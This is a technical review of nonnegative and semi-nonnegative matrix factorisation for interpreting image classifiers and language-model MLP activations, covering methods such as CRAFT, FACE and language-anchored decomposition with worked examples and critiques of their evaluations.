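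Brightness can be compared within a map but not automatically between maps, because doubling a component and halving its coefficients leaves $ZY$ unchanged. This matters for *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024), which divides pathology images into regions by assigning each position to the component with the largest coefficient. In the example, the bottom right position has equal coefficients for both components. If the analyst scales both components to length one, the coefficients become about 2.2 and 3, and the position is assigned to the second component. The paper also extends the procedure to vision transformers, where each image token comes from one location. It leaves out the class token, which has no location, and assumes that the features are nonnegative.

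### Coding a new picture

Once the analyst has a set of components, a new picture needs only coefficients. For each new column $a$, the task is

$$\min_{y \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - Zy \rVert^2,$$

which is nonnegative least squares. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) note in *CRAFT* that fitting $Z$ and $Y$ together is not a convex problem, but fitting one with the other fixed is. A solver for the new picture therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The update for $Y$ given above also works here, with $Z$ held fixed.

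Solving ordinary least squares and setting the negative coefficients to zero is quicker but gives a different answer. With the components $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the observation $(1,2)$ has ordinary coefficients $-1$ and $2$. Clipping them gives $0$ and $2$, a reconstruction of $(2,2)$ and a squared error of 1. The nonnegative solution is $0$ and $1.5$, with an error of $0.5$. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use the clipped solution as a starting point and can then refine it with

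$$Y \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ Y - \eta\,(Z^{\top}ZY - Z^{\top}A)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size.

The reconstruction error at each position is worth saving along with the coefficients. Suppose the components are $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0)$, as before, and a new picture contains the activation $(0,0,5)$. Its best coefficients are $1$ and $0$, the same as for $(2,0,1)$, but the squared error is 80 per cent of the activation's squared length. The heat map shows the first component at full strength for both activations, and only the error shows that the new one is different.

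### One picture at a time

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* fits a separate factorisation to each picture. The aim is to shorten the explanation, since a reader would need hours to go through even the channels that slightly affect the output. Each NMF group combines a pattern of channels with the places where it occurs, so a reader can learn from one group both that the network detected a floppy ear and where the ear is. For each group, an interface can show a heat map, a synthetic picture optimised to activate the group, and an estimate of the group's effect on each output class. This estimate is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the output would change with it.

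Grouping also discards information. For example, GoogLeNet's various floppy-ear detectors could end up in one group, hiding which kind of ear the network had found. *Building Blocks* treats this as a trade-off and suggests choosing what to preserve. Factorising the activations preserves what the network detected, factorising the gradient preserves what would change its behaviour, and factorising the estimated effects preserves what caused the present output. Gradients and estimated effects generally include negative numbers, so plain NMF would not apply to them directly.

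*Building Blocks* also describes a way to make the groups in one layer correspond to those in a later layer. It splits each activation into one part for every later group, in proportion to the size of its effect on that group. An activation of 6 with effects of 2 and $-1$ on two later groups becomes 4 and 2. Applying NMF to the resulting larger matrix tends to separate activations that affect different groups. The article expresses little confidence in this particular method and calls the interfaces it presents speculative.

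A larger drawback is that **components from separately factorised pictures do not match**. NMF might divide one photograph of a dog into head, body and grass, and a close-up of the same dog into ears, snout and fur. Component 1 of the first is unrelated to component 1 of the second, and some components may have no counterpart. *Building Blocks* therefore warns against reusing one picture's groups on another. Comparing pictures requires factorising them together or coding them all with the same components.

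### A set of pictures

Collins and colleagues took activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and factorised them jointly across sets of 5 to 41 photographs of the same subject. They believed they were the first to apply NMF to the activations of a trained network, although *Building Blocks* had appeared three months earlier.

In photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. With two components, NMF separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it distinguished arms from legs, and with four it added the beam. It also found sensible parts in photographs of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which was among the network's training classes. Each number of components $k$ required a new fit, so the components with $k = 3$ were not produced by subdividing those with $k = 2$, even when they looked like it.

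Collins and colleagues measured how well the heat maps matched real objects by comparing them with outlines that people had drawn. The score is intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. With one component and a step that sharpens the map along edges in the photograph, the method scored 76 per cent for elephants, against 75 for the best of three specialised methods. It scored 51 for the Taj Mahal and 62 for the Statue of Liberty, where the best specialised scores were 91 and 94. The paper describes these results as comparable, which overstates how well the method did on the two landmarks.

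Part of the shortfall may come from how they turned maps into outlines. They counted a position as belonging to a component if its value was in the top quarter across the whole set of photographs. An object that covers half of the total image area therefore cannot score above 50 per cent before sharpening, however good the map is, and one that covers a tenth cannot score above 40 per cent.

On a larger collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, the task was to draw a box around the common object in each of 20 sets of photographs. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 50 per cent. The method got 43.5 per cent of boxes right on average, against 42.0 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy varied widely between objects. Without sharpening, it was 79 per cent for cats and 4 per cent for chairs.

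The experiments also show a limit of scoring components against human outlines. For photographs of motorbikes, two of the three components matched the label "wheel". In the heat maps, one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom, a division the outlines did not make. The scores were best with three to five components, but this partly reflects how finely people had divided the objects.

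Collins and colleagues warn that a single component may pick out the background instead of the object. With more components, there is a less visible problem: **a component can mix the object with its background**. Suppose one channel responds to hulls and another to water, and three positions in photographs of boats give $(2,1)$, $(4,2)$ and $(0,3)$. There is some water wherever there is a hull, because each position in a deep layer covers a large patch of the picture. Two sets of components fit exactly:

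| Components | Coefficients at the three positions |
|---|---|
| hull $(1,0)$, water $(0,1)$ | $(2,1)$, $(4,2)$, $(0,3)$ |
| hull with water $(2,1)$, water $(0,3)$ | $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ |

Nothing in NMF favours the clean pair. The mixture is not visible in the heat map either, because the values for "hull" (2, 4, 0) and "hull with water" (1, 2, 0) differ only in scale. A photograph of a boat in a dry dock would rule out the mixed pair, because its activation $(2,0)$ cannot be built from that pair without subtracting water. The best protection is therefore probably to include pictures that show the object in different surroundings, and to look at each component's channels as well as its map.

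### One class at a time

An analyst can also build the matrix from a whole dataset. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does this, using every position of every probing image, and then uses the resulting components to code new images. Components found this way have the same definition for all classes. However, a pattern that occurs in only one class out of a thousand contributes little to the total error, so NMF with few components may leave it out.

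CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, avoids this problem by factorising one class at a time. It selects pictures by the model's prediction rather than the true label, so to explain "shovel" it uses every picture that the model classifies as a shovel, including its mistakes. One of these mistakes was a photograph of an astronaut on the moon. A conventional heat map showed where the important pixels were. CRAFT's two most influential components were dirt and a kind of trousers people wear to clear snow, which suggests that the model had recognised the usual surroundings of a shovel.

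CRAFT cuts random crops from the selected pictures, enlarges them to the network's input size and averages each channel over all positions in the crop, so each column of $A$ represents one crop. A person can interpret a component by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", the components seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Some of these are background, but a separate component for vegetation is not a failure of the kind described above, because it lets the analyst examine how much the classifier depends on vegetation.

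CRAFT averages activations over positions, so it cannot rearrange the coefficients into a heat map. To make one, it calculates how each coefficient would change if the pixels changed, and passes the result to an existing heat-map method. The coefficients come from nonnegative least squares, which has no simple formula for its solution, so Fel and colleagues differentiate the conditions the solution must satisfy.

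A late layer may merge several concepts, which makes a component hard to interpret. For such a component, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest coefficients, records their activations in an earlier layer and factorises those. The new components divide the old one into sub-concepts.

**Importance.** A component that is easy to recognise may have no influence on the decision. To measure its influence, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score $h$. The importance of component $i$ is its total Sobol index,

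$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim i}}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_{m_i}\, h\bigl(Z(m \odot y)\bigr)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\, h\bigl(Z(m \odot y)\bigr)},$$

where $m_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except $m_i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only the multiplier of component $i$ is free to vary. If the class score is $3m_1 + m_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is $m_1m_2$, so that each component matters only in the presence of the other, both indices are $4/7$. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing components in the order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in the order that an earlier, gradient-based measure gave.

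Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied pictures with the model's predictions and an explanation, then guessed the model's predictions for new pictures. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanation. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heat-map method 1.34. On a difficult task with fossil leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13, too close to show much of an advantage. On the third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes, no method beat the baseline, and CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than without any. The benefit seems to depend heavily on whether the classifier uses something that people can recognise.

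A separate study tested the sub-concepts with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants looked at five crops and picked the one from a different concept, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Experts were right 70 per cent of the time for the original components and 75 per cent for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). For laypeople, the figures were 61 and 67 per cent ($p = 0.043$). Participants also chose whether a sub-concept or its parent suited a crop better, and about three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller group selected for similarity would probably look like a closer match anyway.

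### Low error with changed predictions

A reconstruction with a small squared error can still change the classifier's prediction. Suppose a layer has the activation $(10, 1)$ and the reconstruction is $(10, 0)$. The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 101, so the reconstruction keeps about 99 per cent of the squared length. But if the score for "cat" is half of the first unit and the score for "dog" is six times the second, the original scores are 5 for cat and 6 for dog, and the reconstruction's are 5 and 0. The prediction changes from dog to cat, so an explanation based on the reconstruction would explain a decision that the network did not make.

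In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took pictures that real classifiers had labelled correctly, replaced their activations with reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network. With CRAFT's components, the model still gave the right answer for only 40 per cent of the pictures in the class "Train".

Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for changed predictions:

$$\min_{Z,\,Y \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p \,\Vert\, q\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

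Here $p$ contains the class probabilities that the classifier computes from the original activations, and $q$ those from the reconstruction. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and about 3.1 in the example of the cat and the dog. The absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Multiplicative updates do not work for this objective, which depends on the rest of the network. Bhusal and colleagues use gradient steps and set negative entries to zero after each one, so they can start from NNDSVD without its zeros becoming permanent.

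They compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an older NMF method, on two classifiers, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. The pictures came from ten classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), five of COCO (everyday scenes) and four attributes in CelebA (faces). All methods used 25 components. Two scores test whether the components matter to the classifier. For deletion, the researchers remove the most important components one after another, and the score is higher the faster accuracy falls. For insertion, they start with nothing and add components in order of importance, and the score is higher the faster accuracy recovers. The results for ImageNet and ResNet-34 were:

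| Method | Squared error (mean) | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE has the smallest error but the largest divergence, which supports the argument that a small error does not guarantee a small divergence. FACE's advantage in divergence is small here, though it was much larger for MobileNetV2 (0.221 against CRAFT's 0.400). Some advantage is expected because FACE minimises divergence directly. The mathematical limit is also loose at this level, since a divergence of 0.22 allows a total difference of up to 0.66 out of a possible 2. The deletion score is better evidence because FACE does not optimise it.

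On CelebA, however, the deletion score hardly improved. With ResNet-34, FACE reduced the divergence from CRAFT's 0.110 to 0.021, but the deletion score rose only from 0.604 to 0.635. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that removing a few components disturbs the prediction less when there are only four classes. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. A value of $10^{-5}$ helped on ImageNet and COCO, while values above about 1,000 made the explanations less faithful.

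The extra term depends on $Z$ and $Y$ only through their product, so it is the same for every way of dividing a given reconstruction into components. This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. For faces that the classifier labels "gray hair", CRAFT's leading component showed the hair, ICE's the forehead and FACE's the facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model relies on facial features. Their result shows that the whole reconstruction preserves the prediction, but it does not establish what this component does. A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in the photographs and leave the faces alone.

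The FACE paper acknowledges that it did not test whether people find FACE's components easier or harder to understand. It used only images that the model had classified correctly, so the results do not cover mistakes, such as the astronaut example in CRAFT, where an explanation may be most useful.

### Naming the components in advance

Akash and colleagues (July 2026) object that NMF components have no names. They show photographs of electric guitars in which FACE's leading component highlights a different region each time. FACE fits one set of components to the whole class, so the component is the same pattern of channels in every photograph, and the variation is not the mismatch between separate factorisations described earlier. The component may respond to something that several regions share, such as a colour or texture, or it may be a mixture. In either case, a label based on one photograph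 could be wrong.

Their method, language-anchored decomposition, reverses the usual order. A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for a class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for a guitar. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, then rates each description at every position in a grid. To direct CLIP to a position, the method draws a small red circle there. The ratings form a fixed coefficient matrix $S$, and only the components remain to be fitted:

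$$\min_{Z \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A - ZS \rVert_F^2.$$

For a new picture, the method keeps $Z$ and finds the coefficients from the classifier's activations by nonnegative least squares, without CLIP. The researchers tested it on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. Accuracy here is the share of pictures for which the reconstruction gives the same prediction as the original:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Accuracy |
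|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| Language-anchored | 0.902 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.976 |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.907 | 0.997 |
| Plain NMF, same activations | 0.507 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

CRAFT preserved nearly all predictions in this larger test, so its 40 per cent on "Train" was an unusually bad case. More importantly, plain NMF preserved every prediction, but removing its leading components did much less damage than removing those of the anchored version. Preserving predictions is therefore not enough to show that the leading components are the ones the classifier needs.

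Akash and colleagues interpret the low deletion score as a loss of faithfulness, but redundant evidence in the network could also explain it. If a classifier can recognise a guitar from any one of ten independent signs, its prediction should survive the deletion of several components, even when the factorisation is accurate. Methods that concentrate the evidence in a few components score higher, whether or not the network does so. Comparing two methods by this score is safer when both are also close to the original in other respects.

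The effect of adding components is further evidence that error is a poor guide. Increasing their number from 10 to 50 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.953, although the squared error also rose slightly, from 1.477 to 1.543.

Fixing the names beforehand can hide features that the classifier uses, and these scores do not measure that. The language model can suggest only features that someone would think of describing. If the classifier recognises guitars partly by a watermark in the training photographs, no component will have that name, and the fit has to spread the watermark's channels over "maple neck" and the other named components. Ordinary NMF could return the watermark as an unnamed component.

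### Building a classifier from the components

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) use NMF to build a new classifier. They cut training pictures into overlapping patches, record the activations of a trained network's last convolutional layer for each patch, and factorise these activations. For a new picture, they compute each patch's coefficients by nonnegative least squares and ignore those below a threshold. Each component becomes a node in a graph, and a small network trained on these graphs makes the prediction. The aim is for the components to take part in the decision, so that nobody has to work out afterwards whether they influenced it.

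Three of the four datasets contain photographs of skin lesions, and the fourth is a subset of ImageNet with two classes, ambulances and recreational vehicles. The performance measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With ResNet-50 as the underlying network, the graph model did better than the ordinary classifier on all four datasets, by 3.7 per cent on average. With MobileNet-V2 it did worse on all four, so using NMF components does not always improve performance. The most striking result, an AUC of 0.960 with an average of only two active components out of ten, was measured on about 30 test pictures from a dataset of 200.

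As a control, Hossain and colleagues also deleted components in random order. On the vehicle pictures, the area under the curve was 0.706 when they removed the most important components first and 0.855 when the order was random (lower means the model lost confidence faster). The ranking is therefore informative about the model's decisions. Overlapping the patches only partly prevents the method from splitting an object at a patch's edge.

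The nodes contain more than their components, though. In the notation used here, the starting value of node $i$ is

$$\mathrm{GELU}\Bigl(\tfrac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{ij}\, a_j\Bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the full activation vector of patch $j$ and $y_{ij}$ is the coefficient of component $i$ in it. A node for "dark lesion" thus receives everything that the network recorded about patches with dark lesions, including other components and whatever NMF failed to fit. If one of those patches also shows a ruler, the node can pass the ruler on to the classifier under the name of the lesion. Using only the component's own contribution, $y_{ij}z_i$, where $z_i$ is column $i$ of $Z$, would prevent this, but each node would then carry just a single number's worth of information about the picture.

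## Factorising MLP activations with semi-NMF

An NMF component of an image classifier's activations shows which channels are active together and where in the image. In a language model, one matrix multiplication also shows what a component of the MLP activations adds to the residual stream, because the layer's output is a fixed linear function of its neurons' activations. Shafran and colleagues base their semi-NMF method on this fact.

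### A component as a group of neurons

Let $a$ be the column of $A$ for one token and $v_j$ the $j$th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Leaving aside any constant term, the layer's output is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,a = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Each neuron has its own fixed vector $v_j$, and its activation sets how much of that vector the layer adds to the residual stream. The same sum describes a gated layer, because it makes no difference here which formula produced $a_j$. Replacing $a$ with its reconstruction $Zy$ gives

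$$W_{\text{out}}\,a \approx \sum_i y_i\, W_{\text{out}} z_i.$$

Component $z_i$ is therefore a weighted group of neurons, which writes $W_{\text{out}} z_i$ to the residual stream when its coefficient is 1. For example, if one neuron writes $(1, 0)$ and another writes $(1, 2)$, the component $(3, -1)$ writes $3 \times (1, 0) - (1, 2) = (2, -2)$. At a token where the coefficient is 0.5, it writes half of that, $(1, -1)$.

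The fit minimises the error in the activations, not in the output. In a gated layer, this makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, much as it can depend on an arbitrary sign. Multiplying a neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ by 10 and dividing its $v_j$ by 10 leaves the network's computation unchanged, but it makes the neuron's activations ten times larger, so its errors count 100 times as much in the fit. Multiplying each row of $A$ by the length of the corresponding $v_j$ before fitting would remove this dependence. Shafran and colleagues don't rescale the activations, which may matter little if training keeps most neurons' activations within a similar range.

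### An earlier factorisation of hidden states

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, had already described a transformer's internal vectors as nonnegative sums of patterns. They used BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers, and recorded its hidden states, the vectors of 768 numbers that each layer passes on for each token. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so they expected patterns to persist from layer to layer and fitted one set of components to all the layers together. With the components fixed, the coefficients of a hidden state $x$ solve

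$$\min_{y \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x - Zy \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i y_i.$$

This is the semi-NMF problem with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The method typically uses more components than dimensions. Shafran and colleagues instead impose sparsity on the components $Z$.

One of BERT's components responded to the word "left". At the input, its strongest examples used the word in several senses, but by layer 4 they all used it in the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues then used this component's coefficient alone to separate the verb "left" from the word's other uses in a hand-annotated corpus. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison is slightly unfair to the part-of-speech tagger, because the component's classifier had to learn only this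 one word.

Other components responded to larger patterns. One responded to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6 were unit conversions, but 64.5 per cent were at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also tested a component they had labelled "consecutive adjectives" by editing a sentence that activated it. The coefficient was 9.5 for the original, a string of enthusiastic adjectives from an album review. It was 8.2 with negative adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones and 0 for an unrelated sentence. The drop for neutral adjectives suggests that the component responds partly to expressions of opinion, which the label does not cover. Because these tests changed only the input, they show when a component is active but not what the model does with it.

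### The algorithm

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) derive semi-NMF from k-means clustering in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. K-means assigns every observation to one of $k$ groups and describes it by the group's average. In the notation used here, the averages are the columns of $Z$, and each column of $Y$ has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets the entries of $Y$ be any nonnegative numbers, so a token can belong to several groups to different degrees.

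The algorithm alternates between two updates. With $Y$ fixed, finding $Z$ is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. Shafran and colleagues write it as

$$Z \leftarrow AY^{\top}(YY^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable when two components have nearly the same coefficients. With $Z$ fixed, the coefficients change by

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]_+ + [Z^{\top}Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^{\top}A]_- + [Z^{\top}Z]_+\,Y}}.$$

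$[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $X$ and sets the rest to zero, while $[X]_-$ keeps the negative entries without their minus signs and sets the rest to zero. The square root and the division work entry by entry. In the update for plain NMF, the numerator is $Z^{\top}A$ and the denominator is $Z^{\top}ZY$. With signed data, either can contain negative numbers, so the semi-NMF rule moves each negative part to the other side of the fraction with its sign flipped. All terms are then nonnegative, so $Y$ stays nonnegative.

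Suppose the components are $z_1 = (1, -1)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$, the observation is $a = (1, -1)$ and both coefficients start at 1. The correct coefficients are 1 and 0. The products are

$$Z^{\top}a = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^{\top}Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1\\ -1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first coefficient, the top of the fraction is $2 + 1 = 3$ and the bottom is $0 + 2 = 2$. For the second, the top is $0 + 1 = 1$ and the bottom is $1 + 1 = 2$. The new coefficients are

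$$y = \left(\sqrt{3/2},\ \sqrt{1/2}\right) \approx (1.22,\ 0.71),$$

and the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.28. The second coefficient moves in the right direction, but slowly. After ten updates it is still about 0.33, and after a hundred about 0.04. It never reaches zero, because multiplying a positive number by a positive factor cannot produce zero. (The example is slower than most, because the error has no slope at the correct answer, and so nothing pushes the last bit of the coefficient down.)

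Ding and colleagues prove that neither update can increase the error. For the coefficients, they construct a simpler function that is never below the true error and equals it at the current values. The update sets the coefficients to the values that minimise this function, so the function's new value is no higher than the old error. The true error at the new coefficients is no higher than that value. The update contains a square root because the equation for the minimum contains the square of the new coefficient.

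The guarantee is only that the error does not rise, so the algorithm can settle on a poor local solution. Gillis and Kumar prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* that finding the best solution is NP-hard even with one component, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They also show that a best solution sometimes does not exist. For example, take the observations $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and two components, $(1, \delta)$ and $(-1, \delta)$. These components reconstruct the third observation exactly, with coefficients of $1/(2\delta)$ each, and the other two with an error of about $\delta$. The fit improves as $\delta$ shrinks, but at $\delta = 0$ the components can no longer reconstruct the third observation. With $\delta = 0.01$, both coefficients are 50. An analyst who finds two nearly opposite components with huge coefficients on the same tokens should suspect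 this problem rather than look for meaning in the pair. The constant $\lambda$ probably helps, since it penalises large components.

Ding and colleagues found that semi-NMF coefficients are rarely sparse. On seven ordinary datasets, between 82 and 99.9 per cent of them exceeded a thousandth of their component's average. The mere presence of a component on a token therefore means little, and the analyst should look at which tokens have the largest coefficients. Ding and colleagues also found that a component need not resemble any observation. On random data with three clusters, semi-NMF components tended to lie far from all three. A related method, convex NMF, forces each component to be a weighted average of observations, which kept the components inside the clusters and also made the coefficients sparser. In a small worked example, its error was 0.309, against 0.279 for semi-NMF. The higher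 error might be acceptable for steering, where a component unlike any recorded activation could push the layer into a state that it never normally reaches.

### Making the components sparse

Plain semi-NMF gives almost every neuron some weight in every component. Shafran and colleagues therefore keep only the largest 1 per cent of each component's entries by absolute value in each round and set the rest to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer, this leaves 143 neurons per component. For GPT-2 Small, whose layers are smaller, they keep 5 per cent, or 154 neurons. An entry set to zero in one round can become nonzero in the next, because the update for $Z$ recomputes every entry.

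The proof that the error never rises does not cover this extra step. Deleting 99 per cent of the entries usually increases the error, and the next round starts from there. The method seems to work in practice and has been observed to converge, but convergence is no longer proven.

Shafran and colleagues also rescale each component's coefficients to have length one across all tokens, and rescale the component to compensate. A component that occurs on a single token then has a coefficient of 1 there, and one that occurs equally on 100 tokens has a coefficient of 0.1 on each. The analyst can therefore compare coefficients only within a row of $Y$, as with the heat maps of an image model.

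A reimplementation should use the starting values in the paper's appendix, which draws $Z$ from a standard Gaussian and $Y$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The main text swaps the two distributions, which would make about half the starting values of $Y$ negative. $Y$ has to be nonnegative, and its update rule would never correct the sign of these values because it multiplies them by a positive factor. If $Z$ is updated first, as in the original algorithm, its starting values make no difference.

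### Data and settings

For the main experiments, Shafran and colleagues drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the features of sparse autoencoders. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to write ten sentences that strongly exhibit each concept. They ran these 200 sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small and factorised the MLP activations from several layers of each model, with $k$ set to 100, 200, 300 and 400.

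This is very little text. At 25 tokens a sentence, $A$ would have about 5,000 columns, and $k = 400$ gives two components per sentence. By comparison, Yun and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 200 vectors. The text is also unusual. One component in Llama responded to the word "resonate", as in a campaign that "would resonate more strongly". This may reflect word choices in the generated sentences more than anything about Llama.

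Shafran and colleagues compared settings with two scores. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of a component's similarity to sentences about its labelled concept to its similarity to neutral sentences, so zero means no difference. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the model's text expresses the concept and how fluent it remains when the researchers amplify the component. The components scored about the same as published sparse autoencoders on detection and higher on steering.

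The starting point hardly affected either score. At layer 23 of Llama, for example, the average steering score was 0.47 with a k-means start, 0.45 with a random one and 0.41 with one based on the singular value decomposition, while individual components varied by more than 0.3 around these averages. What changed was the speed:

| Starting point | Average rounds to convergence | Standard deviation |
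|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1,484 | 1,202 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2,474 | 2,068 |
| Random | 3,325 | 2,975 |

K-means is therefore the sensible default. The number of rounds varies so much between layers that an analyst should monitor the error rather than rely on a fixed number. The three starts may find different components even when their average scores are similar.

The results on sparsity are less clear than the paper suggests. Shafran and colleagues conclude that keeping 1 per cent of the entries is best for both scores. That is true of steering, where 1 per cent gave the highest average at all five layers they tested in Llama (0.45 at layer 23, against 0.41 for 5 per cent and 0.34 for 10 per cent). The average detection scores do not support it:

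| Entries kept | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 2.60 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

Keeping 10 per cent was better at four of the six layers, though most of the differences are small compared with the variation between components. The best value for steering is the smallest in the comparison, so an even smaller one might do better.

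### Merging components

Because each component is a list of neurons, the analyst can check which neurons two components share. Shafran and colleagues marked the strongest neurons in each component and counted the overlaps. The components for the days of the week shared many neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen components. Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the weekdays.

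To find such groups automatically, they applied semi-NMF again, to the components themselves. The first factorisation gives $A \approx Z_0Y_0$. The second treats the columns of $Z_0$ as data and describes them with fewer components, $Z_0 \approx Z_1Y_1$. After four levels, with 400, 200, 100 and 50 components, the result is

$$A \approx Z_3\,Y_3\,Y_2\,Y_1\,Y_0.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts all the matrices together to reduce the error in $A$. The entries of $Y_1$ show which first-level components belong to each second-level component. Multiplying the coefficient matrices gives the strength of a component at any level on each token.

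Suppose the component for Saturday is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the one for Sunday is $(2, 0, 1)$. If both must share one component at the next level, the best choice is $(2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with a coefficient of 1 for each. The shared neuron keeps its full weight, and the neurons that distinguish the two days drop to half of theirs.

Shafran and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with 200 sentences about units of time. Components for individual days merged into broader ones, such as one that responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and these merged into one for days of the week in general. They relate this to feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, where one feature of a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower features of a larger one. If a model builds "Tuesday" from neurons for "day" plus a few specific to Tuesday, a larger dictionary should contain features for both.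 Splitting would then reflect how the model represents days, whereas some researchers regard it as a flaw of the training method.

A second set of trees, from more general sentences, covers subjects such as dining and music. In one tree, components with related grammar but unrelated meanings merged. Shafran and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand from a larger pool, so the trees do not show how often a merge makes sense.

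### Amplifying the weekday neurons

The overlaps come from the factorisation, so they could reflect the method more than the model. To test this, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the neurons that all seven weekday components shared or the neurons that belonged to only one of them. They measured the change in the logits of the seven weekday tokens, which are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities.

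| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | **2.0** | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | **0.5** | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | **2.5** | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | **4.5** | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | **1.3** | −1.9 | −2.6 |
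| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | **2.4** | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **2.6** |
| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons raised the logit of each day's token by 4.7 to 6.0. A rise of 5.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 330 relative to a token whose logit stays the same. Each day's own neurons raised that day's logit, and they lowered the logits of the other days in 40 of 42 cases.

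The rows for single days are the most convincing evidence in the paper. In all seven, the largest increase is for the right day, which would almost never happen by chance. The result also depends on the later layers of GPT-2, which the factorisation did not use.

The negative numbers and the bottom row are harder to interpret, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If amplifying Tuesday's neurons lowered the logit of every word in the vocabulary by about 2.7, it would not be suppressing the other days in particular. A rise of 5.8 for all the weekdays means much less if months, colours and verbs also rise by 5. The table doesn't include other words for comparison or a row for randomly chosen neurons, though both would be easy to add.

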